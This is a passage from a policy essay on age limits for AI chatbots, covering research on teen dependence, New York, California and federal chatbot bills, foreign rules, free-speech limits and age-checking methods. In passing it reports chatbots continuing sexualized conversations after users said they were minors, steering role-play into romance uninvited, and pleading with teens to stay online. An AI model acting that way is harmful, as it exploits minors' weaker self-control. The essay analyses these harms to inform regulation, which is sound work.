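Other research suggests that loneliness may be a poor sign of which young people are at risk. KEYT, a Californian television station, describes a study in which loneliness and the number of friends barely predicted whether a young person would become dependent on AI. Feeling like a burden to other people predicted it much better. Freeland Fisher, in *What we miss when we’re missing relationship data*, draws a similar lesson from a 2026 study by the Rithm Project, an organisation concerned with human connection.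 Young people who never befriend a chatbot may still be at risk if they turn to AI instead of people when they are in trouble. This group could include a popular boy who hides his troubles from his friends.

These findings are correlations too, so they don't prove that feeling like a burden causes dependence. But an age limit only needs a good predictor, and feeling like a burden seems to predict dependence better than the size of someone's social circle does. *New youth study points beyond phones in New York's mental health debate* (2026) describes an international study with a similar result, in which young people's overall wellbeing was more strongly linked to safety at home, family finances and supportive relationships than to online habits. Teenagers of the same age can differ greatly in all of these.

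To study dependence on chatbots, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, searched 895,600 posts from 260 Reddit communities using keywords for themes such as attachment and distress. They then used a language model to identify posts probably written by 13- to 17-year-olds and, after further filtering, analysed quotations from 3,930 posts. Some writers described comfort, a chance to explore who they were, or practice for difficult conversations. Others described lost friendships, trouble at school and a dependence they couldn't break. Some felt guilt or grief over a chatbot even though they knew it was artificial.

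Because Namvarpour and colleagues looked for signs of overreliance, we can't use their study to estimate how common it is. But the study does show that the same features can cause both benefit and harm. A chatbot that is available at two in the morning and never gets impatient is useful to a teenager rehearsing how to come out to a parent, but it is also hard to stop using.

Testers can avoid some of the problems with surveys by posing as teenagers and recording the chatbot's answers. The missed parental alerts that Fowler described came from a test like this, and Namvarpour and colleagues cite earlier studies in which chatbots continued sexualized conversations after the user said they were a minor. These tests are good evidence of what a product will do, but not of whether the answers would harm a real teenager. To learn whether age matters, a tester would also have to repeat the same script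 while posing as an adult. If a chatbot encourages an eating disorder in both tests, its maker should fix the problem for everyone.

The evidence of benefit has similar weaknesses. In the Digital Wellness Lab survey, 84 percent of Brazilian teenagers, 68 percent of French ones and 61 percent of Americans said that AI helped them understand material more deeply. In both Brazil and the United States, 59 percent said its advice helped them make informed decisions. But students can feel that they understand material and still fail an exam on it, and many in the survey also used AI to skip the learning. Nearly half of the Americans said they felt less creative when using it.

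More than half of the teenagers in each country also took the same topics to parents or friends, which is somewhat better evidence against the fear that chatbots are replacing people. Gallup found that about 93 percent of its respondents had at least one strong in-person friendship. These results are consistent with most young people using chatbots as well as talking to other people, while a minority get into serious trouble, but they don't measure how large that minority is.

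### How many people in danger are minors?

Transformer points out that nobody keeps an official count of children harmed by chatbots. It combines OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 percent of users show signs of suicidal planning in a given week with Pew Research's finding that about two-thirds of American teenagers have used a chatbot, and infers that a significant number of teenagers discuss suicide with one. That inference is probably right, but OpenAI's estimate covers users of all ages, and the rate among minors could be higher or lower.

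To see how much this matters, suppose again that a tenth of users are minors. The table gives the results if minors are as likely as adults to show signs of suicidal planning in a given week, three times as likely, or nine times as likely.

| Likelihood for a minor compared with an adult | Minors showing signs, per 1,000 minors | Minors' share of all users showing signs |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 1.5 | 10% |
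| 3 times | 3.8 | 25% |
| 9 times | 7.5 | 50% |

Minors would have to be nine times as likely as adults to show signs of being suicidal before they made up half of the users who show them. Even then, more than 99 percent of minors would show no such signs in a given week. A rule that covers all minors and no adults is therefore a very inaccurate way to find suicidal users.

The calculation weakens the case for age limits less than it may seem to, because it covers only one week and one kind of harm. Many more teenagers will go through a crisis at some point before they turn 18. Some harms also depend on age itself. Sexual role-play with a 13-year-old is wrong whether or not the child shows any distress, so a company can justify refusing it without suicide statistics.

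### Reasoning matures before self-control

Developmental psychology offers a more general reason to treat minors differently. In *Adolescents' Cognitive Capacity Reaches Adult Levels Prior to Their Psychosocial Maturity* (2019), Grace Icenogle and colleagues tested 5,227 people aged 10 to 30 in 11 countries. They measured cognitive capacity, which underlies logical thinking, and psychosocial maturity, the ability to restrain oneself in emotional, exciting or risky situations. On average, cognitive capacity reached adult levels at around 16, but psychosocial maturity did so only after 18. The researchers call this difference a "maturity gap".

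A 16-year-old may reason about as well as an adult when calm, but show worse judgement when upset or excited. Icenogle and colleagues conclude that the law can reasonably set a lower age where calm reasoning matters most and a higher age where self-restraint does.

The gap fits the Reddit posts rather well. Most 16-year-olds can do the reasoning needed to know that a chatbot is software. Closing the app at midnight, when the chatbot has just told them how much it will miss them, requires self-control. A notice that the chatbot is an AI helps them understand what it is but does much less to help them log off.

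But the study compared people of different ages at one time rather than following the same people as they grew up. It describes averages, and plenty of 15-year-olds have more self-control than plenty of 25-year-olds. It also didn't test anyone's behaviour with a chatbot. Applying its findings to companion chatbots seems reasonable, since a chatbot that flirts or pleads creates the kind of emotional situation in which self-control is harder, but an experiment with chatbots would be better evidence.

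### Choosing between 13, 16 and 18

Transformer traces the most common age threshold on the internet, 13, to an American privacy law that restricts collecting data on younger children without a parent's consent. Most social media services responded by requiring users to be at least 13. The threshold has little to do with the research above. If calm reasoning matures at about 16, 13 is a plausible age to start using a chatbot with some supervision, but a poor age to get the adult version.

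A minimum age of 16 suits uses that mainly require calm reasoning, such as checking whether a chatbot's summary of a news story is accurate. Younger children can still use chatbots for homework help. The maturity a use requires also depends on the consequences of a mistake, and a 12-year-old who gets a false answer about photosynthesis will lose a mark or two. Teaching children to check answers and steering them towards explanations instead of finished essays deals with most of that risk and, unlike a ban, lets them keep the help.

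An age limit of 18 is easier to defend for intimate role-play, because such role-play is designed to involve strong emotions and teenagers lose little by going without it. The developmental findings would even support a higher limit, since self-control is still maturing after 18. The reasons for setting the limit at 18 are moral and legal. Most legal systems treat people as adults from that age, and Mill then places the burden of proof on whoever wants to interfere with their choices.

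At the Senate hearing where Garcia asked for under-18s to be kept off chatbots altogether, Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media said that children below a certain age shouldn't have AI companions. Torney's proposal follows the research more closely because it concerns products meant for emotional connection. Garcia's would also stop minors from using chatbots to learn algebra, even though the danger mostly arises in other uses.

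Ordinary help and intimate role-play are harder to separate in a general-purpose chatbot, because both can happen in one conversation. Namvarpour and colleagues found users complaining that a role-play had turned romantic or sexual when they didn't want it to. A 15-year-old might ask for help with a scene from *Romeo and Juliet* and, 40 messages later, have the chatbot calling her its love. So a company has to enforce the limit on intimate role-play throughout the conversation, not just at the start.

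Personal advice falls in between. A boy asking what to do about a break-up is probably upset, so the maturity gap applies, but he may also need an answer. More than 30 percent of the American and Brazilian teenagers in the Digital Wellness Lab survey often asked AI about topics such as health or college planning. It makes sense to let teenagers ask these questions, but to answer them more carefully and encourage them to talk to someone they trust.

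### Who gets the wrong version

Suppose a 17-year-old girl with close friends and a calm home writes horror stories, and her teen account blocks help with the goriest scenes. Her 19-year-old brother is in his first term at university, sleeps badly, and has started telling a chatbot that he is a burden to everyone he knows. He gets the adult version, although turning 18 changed his account settings and did not make him less vulnerable. The age limit has therefore erred in both possible ways, by restricting a resilient teenager and leaving a vulnerable adult unprotected.

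The usual reply is that age is easy to use, public, and the same for everyone. To sort the brother and sister correctly, a company would have to ask users whether they feel like a burden and whether they are safe at home, or infer the answers from their conversations. Many people would lie or refuse to answer. The company would also hold a list of its most easily influenced customers, which would be very valuable to anyone trying to sell them something.

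A date of birth, by contrast, reveals nothing shameful. An age limit is public, so a court can tell whether a company followed it. A company also can't quietly redefine 18, whereas it could adjust a secret vulnerability score to spare its most profitable users. The claim that age limits are cheap is the weakest part of the reply, because asking for a birthday costs almost nothing but checking the answer can be expensive.

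This is a strong defence of some age-based restrictions, especially those that take little away from minors and address a danger that is clearly greater for them, such as restrictions on intimate role-play. It is a weak defence of excluding everyone under 18 from general-purpose chatbots, because millions of teenagers would lose a tutor and a source of advice, and the 19-year-old would be no safer.

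## What chatbot laws now require

New York and California both passed chatbot laws in 2026 that restrict the features available to users under 18 without barring them from chatbots. Neither law does much for the 19-year-old brother, although California requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for users of any age who express suicidal thoughts.

Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, considers these two laws the most comprehensive so far. The forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states. By July, 12 states had passed some kind of consumer chatbot safety law, according to LaCasse in *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*.

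A legislature that wants to protect minors also has to decide how much effort companies must make to identify them. California's first chatbot law, SB 243, published as the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), gave extra protections only to users the company knew were minors, which gives companies a reason not to find out users' ages. A stricter rule would also cover users the company should have known were minors, such as one who keeps mentioning ninth-grade homework. New York and California now go further, generally requiring companies to give users the version meant for minors until their age is established.

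### When a general-purpose chatbot counts as a companion

Many of these laws apply to "companion" chatbots, which they define much more broadly than apps that offer a simulated romantic partner. California's definition covers a system that gives human-like responses, can sustain a relationship over several interactions and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs". Eichen and Leong (2026) explain in *Adam's Law* that this definition depends on what the chatbot can do, regardless of what its maker designed it for. They think the law is likely to reach some general-purpose chatbots. The law exempts customer service bots, some video game characters and stand-alone voice assistants.

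The New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), or S9051B, applies to any generative AI system that people can write or speak to in ordinary language and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses". This definition doesn't mention social needs, and it seems to cover every general-purpose chatbot. The law exempts customer service, research and technical tools, but only if they can't answer questions on other subjects. For example, a spreadsheet assistant loses its exemption if it will also discuss a break-up. Colorado's 2026 law has a similar reach, since it requires age estimation for any publicly available conversational AI service, according to Eichen and Leong.

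Legislators have a good reason to write broad definitions. If a law covered only apps marketed as companions, a company could avoid it by changing its advertising. The law would also miss romances that start as homework conversations, which can happen on any capable chatbot. But a broad definition applies rules written for companions to a chatbot explaining photosynthesis. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that companies are trying to get rules written that exempt some of their key products.

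### New York's twelve unsafe features

Governor Kathy Hochul signed S9051B on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It lists twelve kinds of unsafe feature. Four are features that few people would want any child to encounter: promotion of suicide, self-harm, disordered eating or drug abuse; sexually explicit material; encouragement to keep secrets, withdraw from people or avoid professional help; and answers that put engagement ahead of the chatbot's own safety rules.

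The other eight concern simulated relationships. A chatbot may not suggest that it is human, alive or capable of emotion, or deceive minors about being a machine. It may not imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or authority over them. The law also bars flattery, outputs framed as personal opinions or emotional appeals, unprompted questions about feelings, and some uses of personal information from earlier conversations. The attorney general can ban other features that simulate companionship.

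Some of this describes ordinary good teaching. "I think your second paragraph is stronger than your first" is framed as a personal opinion. A chatbot that plays Juliet so a student can rehearse Romeo's lines presents itself as a fictional human. If the 15-year-old with the violent stepfather asks what counts as abuse, the chatbot may go further than the law allows by asking whether she feels frightened. Gluck told LaCasse that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins", so a cautious company will probably make its teen version rather cold.

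New York's rule on memory could do serious harm because it bars a chatbot from using what someone said about their health, wellbeing or personal life more than twelve hours earlier or in any previous session. If a boy mentions suicide at four o'clock and returns at six, he may already be in a new session, where the chatbot couldn't use what he said. OpenAI's safety summaries are meant to carry such warnings from one conversation to the next, but New York's text makes no exception for them. The attorney general may be able to fix this through regulations. California's definition of persistent memory avoids the problem by excluding information needed for a child's safety.

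A company can offer the twelve features to a user only if it doesn't know the user to be a minor and has determined by a permitted method that they aren't one, so it can't offer them to someone whose age it hasn't checked. Until the state issues detailed rules, the company can use any reasonable age assurance method that guards against evasion and keeps little data. It can rely on a user's own statement of age only when the user says they are a minor. It must offer more than one method, including at least one that doesn't need government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company. It must delete the information immediately after the check, unless another law requires keeping it.

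The law sets penalties of up to $25,000 per violation but doesn't define how to count violations. If each flattering answer to a user whose age hadn't been checked were a violation, a thousand of them could cost $25 million, far more than age checks would.

### California's choice between checking and protecting everyone

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), the operator of a companion chatbot must either determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children.

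An operator that checks age will often rely on a signal from the user's device or app store, which places the user in an age bracket. If the signal can't show whether the user is a minor, as when someone uses a web browser, the operator must have "reasonably determined" that the user isn't one. According to Eichen and Leong, the state's proposed regulations would accept face-based estimates, government ID and cryptographic proofs of age, but not the user's own word. A teenager may therefore get an easier check in the app than in a browser, because the app's signal can rest on a birth date that someone typed in when setting up the phone.

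If an operator chooses to protect everyone, adults get the default settings meant for children until the operator actually knows that they aren't children. These defaults switch off push notifications and memory between conversations, and they limit use to one hour per session and two hours a day. A programmer couldn't use a chatbot throughout the working day under these limits. Few general-purpose services could keep their paying customers on those terms, so in practice most will have to check ages.

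A parent whose account is linked to a child's can change the child's default settings. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be conscious, giving the child excessive praise, or encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support. These rules overlap with New York's, but words such as "excessive" and "reasonable" leave more room for normal conversation.

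California's law also handles the girl with the violent stepfather better than New York's. It expressly allows a chatbot to give children age-appropriate information about abuse and neglect. If she seems to be in imminent danger of suicide, the operator must either notify a linked parent, which it may do only if that doesn't risk serious harm to her, or give her a direct way to reach a crisis line. But another clause, which doesn't repeat the exception for dangerous parents, requires the operator to notify a parent, "if practicable", once it knows that a child has seriously self-harmed because of the conversations.

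#### Why an operator might exclude minors

Most of SB 1119 applies only to operators that allow children to use their chatbots. An operator that excludes children must still determine users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. But it is exempt from the requirements for risk assessments, parental controls, a child crisis protocol and independent audits, and it avoids most of the risk of being sued by a child's family. If an operator allows children, a public prosecutor can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

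A startup with 50,000 Californian subscribers who each pay $10 a month would earn $120,000 a year from minors if 1,000 of those subscribers were under 18. To keep the minors, it would have to assess its product's risks to children before every major release, build a system of linked parent accounts and test its safety controls on families every two years. (It could put off audits until 2032 if its revenue stayed below $500 million.) Because one lawsuit could easily cost more than the minors pay, the sensible business decision is to exclude them.

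Business groups had raised a similar worry. The American Innovators Network argued that the bill would impose disproportionate costs on startups, according to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft. The group was lobbying for lighter duties, but its point about costs seems right, since a company with a hundredth of the users doesn't pay a hundredth as much for a risk assessment. OpenAI is in a different position because it has already built a teen version and would lose far more young users by excluding them.

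This incentive is useful when it leads a maker of erotic role-play to keep teenagers out, but harmful when it leads a small company to close a good general-purpose chatbot to a 16-year-old who wanted help with chemistry. The law treats the two exclusions alike. The incentive may also leave teenagers with only a few very large providers.

Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, a year earlier. He wrote in the veto message, which appears in a California Legislature analysis, that he wanted to protect children in a way that "does not effectively ban the use of the technology altogether". SB 1119 contains no ban, but for many companies, banning minors is the cheapest way to comply with it.

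### The GUARD Act after committee

The federal GUARD Act is stricter. As introduced by Senator Josh Hawley in October 2025, it would have required every user of almost any AI chatbot to create an account and prove their age. The Senate Judiciary Committee replaced that text in May 2026. The new version, printed in the U.S. Senate's *Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue Act of 2025* (2026), requires accounts and age checks only for "AI companions" and bars minors from using them.

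Much therefore depends on what counts as an AI companion. To qualify, a chatbot must simulate "a sustained interpersonal relationship or emotional interaction with the user" and do at least one of several other things. These include persistently showing affection, keeping up a persona while presenting itself as a fictional character or a sentient being, and taking part in interactions that involve "emotional disclosures from the user".

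Users tell nearly every general-purpose chatbot about their feelings. Suppose a recent widow tells ChatGPT that she can't bear the empty house, and it replies kindly. That one exchange might make ChatGPT an AI companion if "sustained" describes only the relationship, but not if it also describes the emotional interaction. Under the original bill, the test was whether a chatbot was "designed to encourage or facilitate" such interaction, so a company could have argued that it had built a tool for work. Under the committee's version, the test is what the chatbot does, which weakens that argument.

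On the day the law took effect, 180 days after enactment, a covered company would have to freeze every existing account until its owner proved they were an adult. Minors would lose the whole product, including help with algebra. A company might avoid coverage by making its chatbot refuse to discuss feelings, but the chatbot would then turn away the girl who asks about her stepfather. The company might instead move companionship features into a separate product and keep the rest open, but people would still confide in the ordinary version.

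Companies could verify age using government ID, bank or device records that trace back to verified ID, or any other commercially reasonable method that can identify an adult. A typed birth date alone wouldn't be enough, and companies would have to recheck ages periodically. Civil penalties would reach $250,000 per violation, up from $100,000 in the original version.

A few of the bill's duties cover all publicly available chatbots. These chatbots would have to disclose at the start of a conversation that they are AI, and regularly tell users that they don't provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services. The bill would also make it an offence to offer a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct or induces them to kill themselves.

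### The House and Senate packages

On 29 June 2026 the House of Representatives passed a much milder bill, the KIDS Act, by 267 votes to 117, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). The chatbot part of this package of child safety measures, the SAFE BOTs Act, would not ban any product. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, a provider would have to tell minors that they are talking to an AI, give them crisis hotline details when they bring up suicide, and adopt reasonable policies on matters such as sexual exploitation, gambling and drugs.

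These duties apply when the provider knows, or should have known, that a user is a minor. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The House Passes the KIDS Act*, a court would probably ask what "a reasonably diligent person would have learned". This standard pushes companies to notice obvious signs that a user is a minor, but does not require them to collect anyone's ID. According to Tech Policy Press' *Bipartisan Smorgasbord of Children's Online Safety Legislation Passes the House*, an earlier version applied only if a company knew a user's age or wilfully disregarded it, which critics thought too weak.

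The U.S. Senate's *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026) would combine a machine-readable signal that shows only whether someone is 18 with independent audits and a ban on advertising targeted at children. A Senate committee has also advanced four bills on addictive design and chatbots. Several senators call the House package "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

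The two chambers mainly disagree about a "duty of care", which the Senate's Kids Online Safety Act includes and the House package leaves out. It would legally require platforms to take steps to prevent certain harms to minors. They also disagree about how far the House text would override state law. Senator Maria Cantwell said it would have blocked landmark cases against social media companies in California, while Representative Frank Pallone said it was written to let states pass stronger laws, according to Axios' *House vote sets up Senate clash over kids' online safety* (2026). A coalition of 44 state attorneys general shared Cantwell's worry, PYMNTS reports.

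Neither chamber had conceded by the autumn. Just before the midterm election recess, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked the Senate to pass its bill by unanimous consent, and Senator Rand Paul objected. Roll Call's *Houchin looks to push kids social media ban in lame duck* (2026) describes members of both chambers refusing to compromise on the duty of care. Any bill this Congress hasn't passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse, so companies have to plan for the state laws first.

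| Law or bill | Chatbots covered | Withheld from minors | Proof of age | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York S9051B | Nearly all general-purpose chatbots | Twelve kinds of feature, including flattery and simulated relationships | A reasonable check; a user's word counts only if they say they are a minor | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | Chatbots able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Romance and excessive praise; by default, memory, notifications and long sessions | Device signal or reasonable determination, unless everyone gets child protections | Age duty 1 January 2027; most others 1 July 2027 |
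| GUARD Act, committee text | AI companions, perhaps including general-purpose chatbots | The whole product | ID, records based on ID, or another commercially reasonable method | 180 days after enactment |
| KIDS Act, chatbot part | Chatbots generally | No whole product; adds disclosures, crisis resources and safety policies | No general check; applies if the provider knows or should know | If enacted |

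### Rules outside the United States

Australia bases its rules on the kinds of answers a chatbot can give. Industry codes registered by its eSafety Commissioner, which have applied to chatbots since March 2026, require providers to keep minors away from sexual content and from material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A provider whose chatbot can produce such material may need to check users' ages before allowing it. The codes therefore don't restrict a homework chatbot if its maker has dealt with the dangerous answers, but New York's rules on opinions and flattery would still apply to it.

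The European Union's AI Act is unusual in explicitly protecting vulnerable adults. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, if the system materially distorts their behaviour and is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Nobody has to classify users to comply, because the ban applies to the exploitation. The ban would cover a chatbot that pressures a lonely pensioner into buying things, but it offers little help to a pensioner who becomes dependent on a chatbot that is merely pleasant. In November 2025 the European Parliament called for a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent, in a non-binding resolution.

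Britain's Online Safety Act applies poorly to private chatbot conversations, so in February 2026 the government announced that it would extend the act's duties on illegal content to all chatbot providers. Those duties would protect people of every age, but much bad advice is legal, so they would not cover it.

China's internet regulator has proposed sorting users by more than age. Its December 2025 draft rules for AI services that imitate human personality would require a guardian's consent before a minor could use one for emotional companionship. Providers would also have to assess users' emotions and dependence, remind them to pause after two hours, and have a person take over when someone explicitly threatened suicide. Elderly users would name an emergency contact. To comply, providers would have to monitor their adult users closely.

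### Free speech and proof of age

American legislatures also have to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to restrict speech. The Supreme Court's most important ruling on online age checks is *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided in June 2025. The court voted six to three to uphold Texas's age-check law for pornographic websites, one of the laws with a one-third threshold.

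The result depended on how strictly the court tested the law. Under strict scrutiny, a government must have a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it, and few laws survive. Intermediate scrutiny requires an important interest and a law that doesn't burden substantially more speech than necessary. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for the majority, applied intermediate scrutiny. He reasoned that states' power to forbid minors to see material that is obscene for them includes the ordinary means of enforcing that ban, such as asking for ID. He concluded that the law burdened adults' speech only incidentally, because their right to see the material doesn't include a right to avoid proving their age first. Justice Elena Kagan, in dissent, argued for strict scrutiny because the law made protected speech harder for adults to access based on its content.

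Thomas's argument applies only to material that minors have no right to see, but they have a right to read about algebra, elections or what to do when a parent hits them. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the court struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and held that a state can't create new categories of speech to keep from children simply because it thinks they're harmful. An age check on a whole general-purpose chatbot, imposed because some of its output is unsuitable for children, would also restrict their access to material they have a right to see.

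The ruling gives good support to the parts of these laws that concern sexual material, but much less to New York's rule on personal opinions or to a federal ban on AI companions for everyone under 18. The GUARD Act seems to have been drafted with a court challenge in mind, because it declares that protecting children from these products is "a compelling governmental interest", a term from the strict scrutiny test. Judges would decide for themselves whether the interest is compelling, and they would also ask why a ban was needed if a less restrictive rule could work.

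A state's best reply is that it is regulating a product's design. A rule that turns off push notifications applies regardless of their content, so it should be easier to defend than a rule against opinions, which depends on what the answer says. States may also argue that a chatbot's output isn't speech at all. In May 2025, the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to hold that it was. But the same ruling let the company rely on its users' right to receive speech, and a teenager asking about contraception has an interest in the answer whether a person or a machine wrote it.

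A chatbot company could spend years checking IDs under a law that courts eventually strike down. Social media companies already face that possibility in Mississippi, where a law requires them to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent for minors. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce the law while a challenge continued, even though Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who agreed with that order, wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional.

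If a court struck down only New York's age-check requirement, the rest of the law could survive, because it lets judges remove an invalid clause and keep the others. The law would then prohibit the twelve features only for users the company actually knows are minors, which would again give companies a reason to avoid learning users' ages.

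## How age is checked and how often the check is wrong

A law that requires a "reasonable" age check lets the company choose the method. The company can ask the user or a parent, examine a document or the user's face, or study how the user behaves. People often call all of these "age verification". Ma, Dumaru and colleagues (2026), in *Reconceptualizing Age Assurance as a Sociotechnical Problem*, reviewed 85 publications on children's age checks and found that the term covered everything from document checks to self-reported ages. They suggest breaking each check into four parts: the evidence, whoever evaluates it, the resulting claim about age, and the decision based on that claim. A passport and a typed birthday can both produce the claim "over 18", and a chatbot company that receives only the claim can't tell which was used.

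### Asking the user or a parent

With self-declaration, users enter a date of birth or tick a box to confirm their age. It fails whenever a child lies, which is easy to do. It still has some use, because few adults pretend to be children. OpenAI automatically puts anyone who gives an age between 13 and 17 into the teen version of ChatGPT.

Parental confirmation shifts the check from the child to the parent. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes parental control, where a parent sets limits in advance, from parental consent, where the child tries to open something and the parent then approves or refuses. In both cases the company needs to know that the supposed parent is an adult and is responsible for this particular child. An email address proves neither, so a 13-year-old with two email addresses can pose as their own parent.

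Under European privacy law, an online service that relies on consent to process personal data needs a parent's consent for children below a certain age, set between 13 and 16 depending on the country. Lueks and colleagues point out that age-checking services usually fall under the same rule, so they would have to know a child's age before they could check it.

### Checking a document

Document verification collects far more than the user's age. The user typically photographs a passport or driving licence and takes a selfie or a short video. The checker reads the date of birth and compares the user's live face with the photo on the document. The data are harder to fake if the phone can read the document's chip. The checker can instead ask a bank, a mobile network or a government agency that already knows the customer. With a bank, for example, the user logs in and the bank passes on the age.

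Lueks and colleagues rate both routes as highly reliable because both trace back to official documents. But neither works for people without such documents. German law doesn't require an identity document until age 16, so a document check meant to admit 14-year-olds to a teen version could shut many of them out. A document check also shows the checker the user's name and face when only their age is needed, and a bank may learn which services its customers use. If the checker doesn't require a selfie, anyone who can borrow a parent's licence will pass.

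### Estimating age from a face

Facial age estimation needs only an image of the user. A model trained on photographs of people whose ages are known estimates the user's age, and the service compares the estimate with a cut-off. The method doesn't require identifying the user, and the service can delete the image straight away. Lueks and colleagues note that the report on Australia's 2025 age assurance trial considers the method privacy-friendly. They disagree because users have to hand over sensitive biometric data that the checker usually didn't have before.

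The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing public test of these models. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024) began with six algorithms and about eleven million photographs from visa applications, arrests, border crossings and immigration offices. In the August 2025 update, the best algorithms misjudged the ages of 18- to 24-year-olds by an average of roughly two years in posed photographs and about two and a half years in webcam pictures taken at the border, which are probably closer to what a chatbot user would send.

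Estimates also vary a lot for the same person. NIST ran the algorithms on 1,991 self-portraits that the artist Noah Kalina took daily during several periods since 2001. The estimates typically changed by a year or more from one picture to the next, and the first six algorithms overestimated his age by about five years much of the time. In a one-minute phone video of one of the researchers, the estimates shifted when he talked, smiled or frowned, and tended to be higher when he wore thick-rimmed glasses. A second selfie may correct an error caused by a frown, but it won't help someone who consistently looks older or younger than they are.

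### Why mistakes cluster around 18

An error matters only if it puts someone on the wrong side of the cut-off. Suppose the estimates follow a bell curve around each person's true age, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years and so an average error of two years. With a cut-off of 18, someone aged 13½ would pass about 4 percent of the time, someone aged 15½ about 16 percent, and someone aged 17½ about 42 percent. An adult aged 18½ would fail about 42 percent of the time.

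A 30-year-old would almost never fail a check for being over 18. The most accurate algorithm in NIST's test of children's photographs was off by 3.5 years on average for 30-year-olds, which still puts them well above 18. A company can therefore inflate its overall accuracy figure to nearly 100 percent by testing its system on enough 40-year-olds.

Many shops that sell alcohol ask for ID from anyone who looks under 25. An online service can do the same by admitting people whose estimated age is at least 25 and asking everybody else for better proof. The table shows the share of people at each true age that each of three algorithms judged to be 25 or over, based on posed photographs from immigration offices. Hanaoka and colleagues averaged the figures across both sexes and six regions of birth.

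| True age | Regula | Yoti (newest version) | Hangzhuo AIlu |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 24.6% |
| 16 | 1.2% | 3.9% | 44.4% |
| 17 | 2.4% | 6.7% | 52.2% |
| 18 | 4.0% | 8.7% | 59.0% |
| 20 | 12.0% | 24.2% | 71.7% |

With Regula's algorithm, the margin lets through only 2.4 percent of 17-year-olds, but 96 percent of 18-year-olds have to prove their age some other way. Raising the cut-off to 28 lets through only 0.5 percent of 17-year-olds and turns away 99 percent of 18-year-olds. When the margin is wide, a 19-year-old will therefore usually need a document as well as a face check, and one without a document will be unable to prove their age.

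If the software's errors followed a bell curve, only about one in 740 people aged 17½ would pass a check set at 25. Regula's actual rate for 17-year-olds is more than fifteen times as high, probably because the software misjudges the ages of some people, like Kalina, by many years.

Most adults pass without further checks. With every age from 18 to 71 weighted equally, Regula's algorithm sent 7 percent of adults for further checks at a cut-off of 22, 13 percent at 25 and 26 percent at 31. The figure for 25 is about what one would expect, because seven of those 54 ages are below 25. A chatbot with younger adult users would have to send a larger share of them for further checks.

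Newer results haven't removed the trade-off. In NIST's May 2026 update, an algorithm from Dermalog had the lowest rate of minors passing a cut-off of 25, at 1.7 percent, give or take one percentage point, according to Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains*. Singal (2026) reports in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* that rankings change with the ages tested, the demographic groups, the image resolution and the cut-off. A company therefore needs the product that makes the fewest mistakes on its own users, photographed with their own phones, which may not be the top-ranked one. NIST's test also doesn't cover disguises or other deliberate attempts to fool the camera.

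### Where the check happens

The same kind of evidence can reach a chatbot company in three ways. The company, or a contractor such as Persona, can collect it directly. The user's device or app store can store the user's age and send the company an age signal. Or the user can get a reusable credential from a trusted issuer and present it to any service that checks age.

A check by the service is the easiest to start, because it needs no agreement with Apple or a government. But a person who uses five chatbots may have to send a selfie to five companies, each of which has to get its check right. With a device signal, a family enters an age once and every app can use it, but an error in that age also reaches every app that relies on it.

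California's chatbot law lets operators rely on age signals from a user's device, and Ma and colleagues note that the state will require operating-system providers to supply these signals by 2027. But a signal based on a typed birth date is still self-declared. If a father enters his own birthday while setting up his daughter's phone, the apps that use the signal will classify her as an adult.

ITIF's *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* proposes a less demanding system. Congress would require operating systems to offer a "child flag", which a parent could switch on while setting up a device or later in its settings. Apps and websites with age-restricted material would have to check for the flag and block that material on flagged devices. Adults would not have to do anything, because a device without the flag would count as an adult's.

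The child flag would rarely mistake adults for children, except when they borrow a child's tablet, so nearly all its errors would be missed children. If parents set the flag for 60 percent of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18, ChatGPT would treat the other 40 million as adults. That is over three times as many as OpenAI's software would miss at its reported 12 percent error rate. Parents would have to set the flag for 88 percent of these young users to match the software. The children without flags would also tend to be those whose parents pay less attention, and they may need the protection most.

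The flag is still a good addition to other checks, but on its own it leaves too much to parents. When a parent has set it, a company has strong evidence that the user is a child and doesn't need to ask anyone for a selfie.

### Proving "over 18" without giving a name

A reusable credential can be much more private than a photo of a passport. With suitable cryptography, a person can prove that they are over 18 and reveal neither their name nor their birthday:

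1. The user proves their age once to an issuer, such as a licensing agency or a bank.
2. The user's phone creates a secret key and a matching public key. The issuer puts the public key and the date of birth into a small file and signs it digitally. Anyone who changes the file afterwards spoils the signature.
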